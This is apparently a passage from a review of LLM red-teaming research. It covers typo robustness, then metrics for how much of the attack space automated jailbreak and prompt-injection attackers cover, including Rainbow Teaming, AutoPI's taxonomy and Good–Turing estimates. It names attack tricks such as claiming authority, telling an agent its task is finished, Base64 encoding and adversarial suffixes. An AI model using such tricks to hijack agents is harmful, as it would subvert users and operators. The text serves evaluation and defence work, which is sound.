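Zhu and colleagues applied the same edits to four tasks, so the effects can be compared. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. In PIQA, the model chooses which of two ways of doing an everyday task would work, and in HellaSwag it chooses the most likely continuation of a text. Only GSM8K requires calculation. The table shows how many points of accuracy were lost when 10% of words were edited. The first two columns are averages for four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

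| Task | Open models, wrong keys | Open models, swaps | GPT-5.4, wrong keys | GPT-5.4, swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 9 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| PIQA | 16 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| HellaSwag | 14 | 15 | 6 | −3 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 24 | 4 | 15 |

On the open models, both kinds of typo lowered accuracy on every task. Swaps lowered it most on GSM8K, and wrong keys lowered it most on PIQA. The contrast is clearer in GPT-5.4's results, although they cover only 100 questions per task.

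Raw drops in accuracy also understate the damage on tasks where guessing often succeeds. PIQA has two options, so guessing scores 50%. Wrong keys lowered the open models' average from 80% to 63%, which erased more than half of their advantage over guessing. On GSM8K, where guessing almost never works, accuracy fell by about a fifth, from 69% to 56%.

Zhu and colleagues describe mathematics as the most vulnerable task, but some of the losses on GSM8K probably aren't model failures. A swap can turn "A beekeeper has 12 hives" into "A beekeeper has 21 hives". The edited problem has a different correct answer, so a model that solves it correctly is marked wrong. Among problems that the open models had solved without edits, swaps led to a wrong answer 77% of the time if they affected a number and 33% otherwise. The 33% is still a large effect, but a proper invariance test would leave the numbers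 unedited, as *Brittlebench* does with equations.

The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's experiments gave different results. In the main test, swaps lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 70% to 42%. In a smaller test with the same model, benchmark and edit rate, accuracy fell only from 69% to 68%. Each test used at least 500 problems, so chance can't explain the difference between the two results, but the wording of the rest of the prompt might.

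Redundancy seems to explain some of the differences between tasks. A reader of a BoolQ passage can often work out a misspelt word from the surrounding text, while a mathematics problem usually gives each quantity only once. To test this, Zhu and colleagues added typos to problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Accuracy fell by 21 points when the typos were in the part that mattered and by 2.5 points when they were in the irrelevant sentence.

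An edit's effect on reasoning is a poor guide to its effect on safety. An edit that confuses the model always counts as a success in a reasoning test, but a jailbreak usually works only if the model understands the request. For example, if a small model can't decode Base64, it will get an arithmetic problem written in Base64 wrong, but it also can't comply with a harmful request written that way.

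## Measuring how much of the attack space has been covered

An automated red team can collect thousands of successful attacks that mostly use the same trick. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes an experiment in which researchers at three universities trained models on such collections. They attacked the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 tasks using two tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, each of which trains a language model to write prompt injections. They then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B per tool to resist that tool's successful attacks, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen.

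| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Worst hijack rate after training on the collection | 47.5% | 27.5% |

PISmith found far more attacks, but training on them gave the weaker defence. The final test had only 40 tasks, and the difference was 19 hijackings versus 11. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, but the same pattern appeared in three of the study's four setups.

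The researchers attribute at least part of the gap to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, it tends to reuse that trick on other tasks. Both tools have a check meant to force variety, but it measures differences in wording. RL-Hammer satisfied it by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

PIPETTE gives the attacker an extra reward when a working attack uses a new technique. Agents trained with PIPETTE resisted almost all off-the-shelf injections, and attackers that kept rewriting their injections for about 250 tries broke at most 10% of the same 40 tasks. But PIPETTE also trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so these results can't show how much the extra variety helped.

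A search can have a higher attack success rate (ASR) than another but find fewer distinct vulnerabilities. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an example from *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for attacking AI agents. A search that only refined earlier attacks had an ASR of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only tried new kinds of attack had an ASR of 40.0% and found 81.

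### Rainbow Teaming's grid

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, designed a search that has to look for different attacks. It keeps one prompt in each cell of a grid, with ten risk categories (such as fraud) along one side and ten attack styles (such as role play or misspellings) along the other. It repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a stored prompt at random and a different cell to aim for, favouring cells whose current prompts work badly.
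2. A language model rewrites the prompt twice, once for the new risk category and once for the new attack style. This is the mutation step.
3. If the wording is still too close to the original, the program discards the rewrite.
4. The target model responds to the rewrite, and a judge compares this response with the response to the prompt already in the cell.
5. The more successful prompt keeps the cell. If the cell was empty, the rewrite takes it.

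Rewriting prompts for other cells helps because a trick that works for one kind of harm often needs only small changes to work for another. The search did worse when it ignored its stored prompts or when it rewrote them only within their own cells.

A grid makes coverage easy to calculate:

coverage = filled cells ÷ all cells

Here is a small invented grid with 12 cells:

| | Role play | Misspellings | False authority | Slang |
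|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | Works | Works | Fails | Works |
| Hate speech | Works | Empty | Fails | Empty |
| Cybercrime | Works | Works | Fails | Empty |

Nine cells contain a prompt, so coverage is 9/12, or 75%. Only six of those prompts work, so the share of cells with a successful attack is 6/12, or 50%, and the ASR of the stored prompts is 6/9, or 67%. If another red team sends 500 misspelt fraud requests and 450 succeed, its ASR is 90%, but all its prompts fall in one cell, so its coverage is 1/12, or 8%.

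A filled cell shows only that the search tried something there. Samvelyan and colleagues report this coverage in an experiment on trivia questions sorted by topic, question word and length. The search filled 97% of the cells, compared with 90% for a version that wrote every question from scratch.

In the safety tests, the search ran for 2,000 steps and produced 100 prompts for each target model. The attack success rate (ASR) was about 92% on two Llama models and 98% on Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. All four models are now old. Each cell held one prompt, so an ASR of 92% means that about 92 of the 100 cells had a working attack. In this design, ASR therefore also measures coverage.

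But prompts in different cells may differ less than their labels do. When Samvelyan and colleagues removed the check on wording in step 3, the ASR rose from 92% to 99%, and a measure of word overlap between the stored prompts rose from 0.42 to 0.79. The search had put nearly the same successful prompt in many cells. The program also labels each prompt with its target cell without checking that the rewrite has the intended style.

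Measured coverage also depends on the judge. In a separate test, the search generated 1,000 prompts for 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench. The safety classifier Llama Guard counted 66 successes across 41 behaviours, while JailbreakBench's own classifier counted eight across seven. PAIR generated twice as many prompts using the same attack-writing model, and succeeded on 11 behaviours according to Llama Guard and one according to JailbreakBench's classifier.

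Training on a varied collection of attack prompts still leaves gaps. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on prompts from 12 grids, paired with refusals. The attack success rate of prompts from three other grids fell from 92% to 0.3%, but when they reran the whole search on the fine-tuned model, the rate reached 39%. A developer who tested only with the held-out prompts would have thought the problem almost solved.

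### Training several attackers to fill the grid

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (Wang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar grid to train several specialised language models that can each write new attack prompts, rather than to search for individual prompts as Rainbow Teaming does. It uses 14 risk categories and an extended list of Rainbow Teaming's attack styles.

During training, each attacker model receives a risk category and a style. Its reward depends partly on whether its prompt matches them, which addresses the labelling problem in Rainbow Teaming. A grid also stores the best prompts as training data, so one successful style doesn't crowd out the others.

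Wang and colleagues report a 27.63% improvement in coverage over earlier methods of training attackers. The QD-Score, which adds up the quality of the best prompt in each cell, improved by 25.97%. The targets included GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-Chat. Some of this improvement is expected, because the new method directly rewards attackers for filling the grid and the earlier methods did not.

### AutoPI's taxonomy coverage

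Damianakis and Psounis describe a system, AutoPI, that has the same advantage over its competitors, but they tried to measure how much the advantage mattered. AutoPI attacks agents with prompt injections, using techniques from their taxonomy, PIAtlas. PIAtlas sorts injections by how an attacker constructs the text. Its six classes, such as social engineering and obfuscation, divide into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques.

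Coverage is the share of these units with at least one successful injection:

coverage = units with at least one success ÷ all units in the taxonomy

A failed attempt therefore earns no credit, unlike a filled cell in the trivia experiment. The table compares two versions of AutoPI with two competing attackers, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill, on the open model Qwen3.6-35B. One version of AutoPI tries every sub-technique in turn and reworks the failures. The other only rewrites a single seed prompt from the benchmark. PIMiner uses a library of strategies, and Climbing the Hill trains its attacker by reinforcement learning.

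| Attacker | ASR at equal cost | Classes | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing the Hill | 84.1% | 6 of 6 | 21 of 34 | 38 of 132 |
| AutoPI, rewriting one seed | 68.2% | 5 of 6 | 20 of 34 | 35 of 132 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 of 6 | 22 of 34 | 48 of 132 |
| AutoPI, trying every sub-technique | 42.9% | 6 of 6 | 31 of 34 | 78 of 132 |
| Seed prompt, unchanged | 10.4% | 3 of 6 | 5 of 34 | 5 of 132 |

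Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many scenarios as the broader version of AutoPI but used ten fewer techniques. More than 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. (The coverage figures come from longer runs than the ASR figures, which gave the competing attackers more chances to show new techniques.)

An attacker with more successes usually covers more techniques, because each success is another chance for a rare one to appear. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also compare attackers at equal sample sizes, by repeatedly drawing 98 successes at random from each attacker's collection and averaging the number of techniques found. The broader version of AutoPI averaged 22.9 techniques, PIMiner 20.4 and Climbing the Hill 16.5. With equal samples, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrank from nine techniques to two and a half.

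Comparing attackers on equal numbers of successes can still mislead if one combines more techniques in each injection. On a second benchmark, with eight successes per attacker, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and AutoPI covered 8.8. But each of PIMiner's injections had about five technique labels, while AutoPI's had fewer than two.

Percentages can also make small differences look large. The paper's abstract reports that AutoPI's class coverage was 25% to 400% higher than its competitors' against Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI covered five classes, while its competitors covered four, two and one, and each attacker had only four to six successes.

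### Checking for circularity

AutoPI generates its injections from PIAtlas, and its coverage is also measured against PIAtlas, so high coverage might only show that it followed the list. Damianakis and Psounis made two checks in addition to using equal samples.

Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the techniques that appeared in each finished injection, regardless of what the attacker had intended. It read each injection three times without knowing which attacker wrote it, and a technique counted if Claude found it in at least two readings. Only 73% of the successes from AutoPI's first pass through the taxonomy showed the sub-technique that AutoPI had requested. A system like Rainbow Teaming, which relies on the intended label, could therefore overstate its coverage.

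For the other check, which doesn't use a taxonomy, the researchers replaced each injection's goal with a placeholder, turned the text into an embedding, and measured how far apart the embeddings were. They also calculated the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different items in a set. A set of four prompts scores 1 if they are all identical, 2 if they form two unrelated pairs of identical prompts, and 4 if they are all completely unrelated.

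PIMiner and the broader version of AutoPI, with 98 successes each, both scored 9.7. With a second embedding model, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AutoPI scored at most 11.8. AutoPI led with both embedding models only after the researchers removed the scenarios that the unchanged seed prompt could break. The embedding results therefore only partly support AutoPI's lead in coverage.

### Coverage depends on the list

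The main objection to every coverage figure is that it depends on a list somebody chose, and a technique missing from that list can't lower the score, however dangerous it is. The score also depends on how detailed the list is. The same successes from AutoPI cover 100% of the classes, 91% of the techniques and 59% of the sub-techniques. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) scores coverage on a list of six threat categories, so a test could reach full coverage with six successes, one in each category.

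*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) measures how coverage depends on the level of detail in the categories, using failures instead of attacks. The researchers sorted 3,211 failed runs into six broad categories, 11 narrower ones and 26 detailed labels. They then drew random samples to see how many runs it took to find the categories at each level. Fifty runs contained every broad and narrower category, but only 80.8% of the detailed labels. Five hundred runs contained 95.4% of the labels, and even 2,000 runs missed some of the rarest.

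The attack space is much larger when techniques are combined. PIAtlas has 8,646 possible pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 sets of three, and FAR.AI's 67 building blocks allow hundreds of millions of valid variants. A test that covers every technique individually may cover almost none of the combinations.

A red team's instructions also limit what it looks for. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacker model 45 versions of its instructions and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions named a broad harm or a very specific one than when they named something in between. Feffer and colleagues conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery".

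A published list allows fair comparisons even if nobody knows how complete it is. Without one, readers often have to rely on a judgement they can't check. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), for example, bases its claim of "strong diversity" on qualitative inspection of the attacks.

A list can also hide a weakness that general attacks miss. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind tests in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood an adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique. Results for each technique would have revealed this weakness, but a single coverage percentage would not, because a technique that works once counts the same as one that works hundreds of times.

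*ASPIRE* accounts for uneven findings with the Gini–Simpson index, the chance that two randomly chosen findings belong to different types. Suppose a test finds 100 vulnerabilities of four types. If 97 belong to one type and one to each of the others, coverage is 100% but the index is only about 6%. With 25 of each type, the index would be 75%.

Another reply to the objection is to let the list grow during the test. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) builds a dictionary of attack strategies from successful injections. The attacker earns an extra reward for a success that the current dictionary explains poorly, and such successes help extend the dictionary. This can find techniques that nobody had listed, but two red teams may build different dictionaries and get scores that they can't compare.

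Embedding-based measures don't need lists, but an attacker can increase the distance between prompts by rewording the same trick, as RL-Hammer did with capital letters. Wang and colleagues raise a similar objection to measures based on word overlap. The attackers also ranked differently under the two embedding models in the AutoPI tests, so the choice of embedding model can matter as much as the choice of list.

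### Estimating what remains unseen

Statisticians have a way to estimate how much a sample has missed. Suppose a red team records 200 successful attacks and sorts them by technique, and 12 techniques appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will show a new technique is:

12 ÷ 200 = 6%

Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, explains why this works. If we remove each success from the sample in turn, 188 of them use a technique that still appears among the other 199. Each of the remaining 12, or 6% of the successes, would have been a new discovery if the red team had found it last.

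*STADS* (2018) applies the same method to fuzzing, a form of software testing in which a program feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to other software to make it fail. In *STADS*, one minus the estimate is the sample coverage, which would be 94% in this example. One divided by the estimate gives the expected wait for something new, here about 17 more successes.

The estimate is rough with only 200 successes. If the 12 varies as counts of rare events usually do, the plausible range is about 3% to 9%. A formula in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that holds for any distribution of techniques:

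error ≤ 1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

Here N is the sample size and γ is the accepted chance of being wrong. With N = 200 and γ = 5%, the error could be as large as 36 percentage points. To guarantee an error of at most 5 points, a red team would need more than 10,000 successes.

A small share of unseen successes can still include many unseen techniques. The missing 6% might be three techniques that each account for 2% of successes, or 60 that each account for 0.1%. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives a simple formula for the total number, in which k is the number of types seen, n the sample size and f₁ the number seen once:

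estimated total = k n / (n − f₁)

If the 200 successes included 30 techniques, the estimated total would be 30 × 200 / 188, or about 32. This estimate is probably too low, because techniques that haven't appeared yet tend to be rarer than those that have.

Researchers have applied these methods to language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) use the Good–Turing estimate to study false answers about facts that rarely appear in training data. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size* uses it to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to one question could have. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) applies the same idea to estimate how many theorems models know. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) is closer to safety testing. It estimates what share of the situations a machine-learning system will encounter in use has too few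 examples in its data, and applies this estimate to sensor data.

None of these studies estimates how many attack techniques a red team has missed, and nobody appears to have published such an estimate for a language model. Making one would take little extra work, since a study that labels its successful attacks by technique, as the AutoPI study does, already has the counts it needs.

But the method assumes that successes are independent draws from one unchanging source. Random combinations of building blocks, like FAR.AI's, come close to meeting this assumption, while Rainbow Teaming and AutoPI violate it because they choose each new attack based on earlier results. A red team using adaptive search could also run a separate random test and base the estimate only on that.

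The estimate also applies only to the attacker that produced the sample. If someone tests 10,000 random capitalisations and labels every success "random capitals", no technique appears only once, so the estimate is 0%. This correctly predicts that more random capitalisations will not reveal a new technique, but it doesn't measure whether role play or verse would.

### What small edits and suffixes cover

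Random edits and adversarial suffixes cover very little of the attack space by most lists of techniques. Misspellings are one of Rainbow Teaming's ten attack styles, so character edits that worked in every risk category would fill at most ten of the 100 combinations of style and risk category. Best-of-N could have coverage this low despite its 89% success rate on GPT-4o. A more detailed list might count scrambling, capitalization and character noise separately, but it would probably divide the other styles too, so the share covered might still be small.

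Damianakis and Psounis don't count changes of case or irrelevant prefixes as added coverage, because the underlying technique stays the same. PIAtlas has a technique for meaningless strings, which would include Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) suffixes. A red team with thousands of different suffixes would therefore cover one technique of 34, or 3%. AutoPI imitates the look of these strings without optimising them, so if one succeeded, the technique would count as covered even though no optimised suffix had been tested.

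Coverage of failure types can be much higher. A tester can apply random edits to requests about any topic, and one shared GCG suffix worked on 84% of new requests to Llama 2. DART's reference prompts also let a tester choose which topics to include. A study could cover every hazard category in a benchmark with a single technique, so researchers need to state which kind of coverage they measured.

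Variants of one seed prompt add breadth only if they change the technique. AutoPI's seed-rewriting version made up to 600 rewrites per scenario, and the successful ones used 20 techniques, compared with five for the unchanged seed. So free rewriting by a language model can add some breadth. But 99% of the successful rewrites kept at least one of the seed's techniques, and all 20 techniques had appeared by the hundredth attempt. The version that tried every sub-technique had found 24 techniques by that point and eventually found 31.

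Timm and colleagues have a formula that discounts similar variants. They measure the similarity of two variants as the number of building blocks they share divided by the number that appear in either, leaving out any block that every variant has. For n equally successful variants whose pairs all have similarity ρ, their effective number simplifies to:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) ρ)

Ten variants with a similarity of 0.1 count as about 5.3 separate attacks. With a similarity of 0.5, ten variants count as about 1.8 attacks, and a thousand count as about two. Random capitalisations of one prompt all use the same blocks, so their similarity is 1 and they count as a single attack, however many the tester makes.
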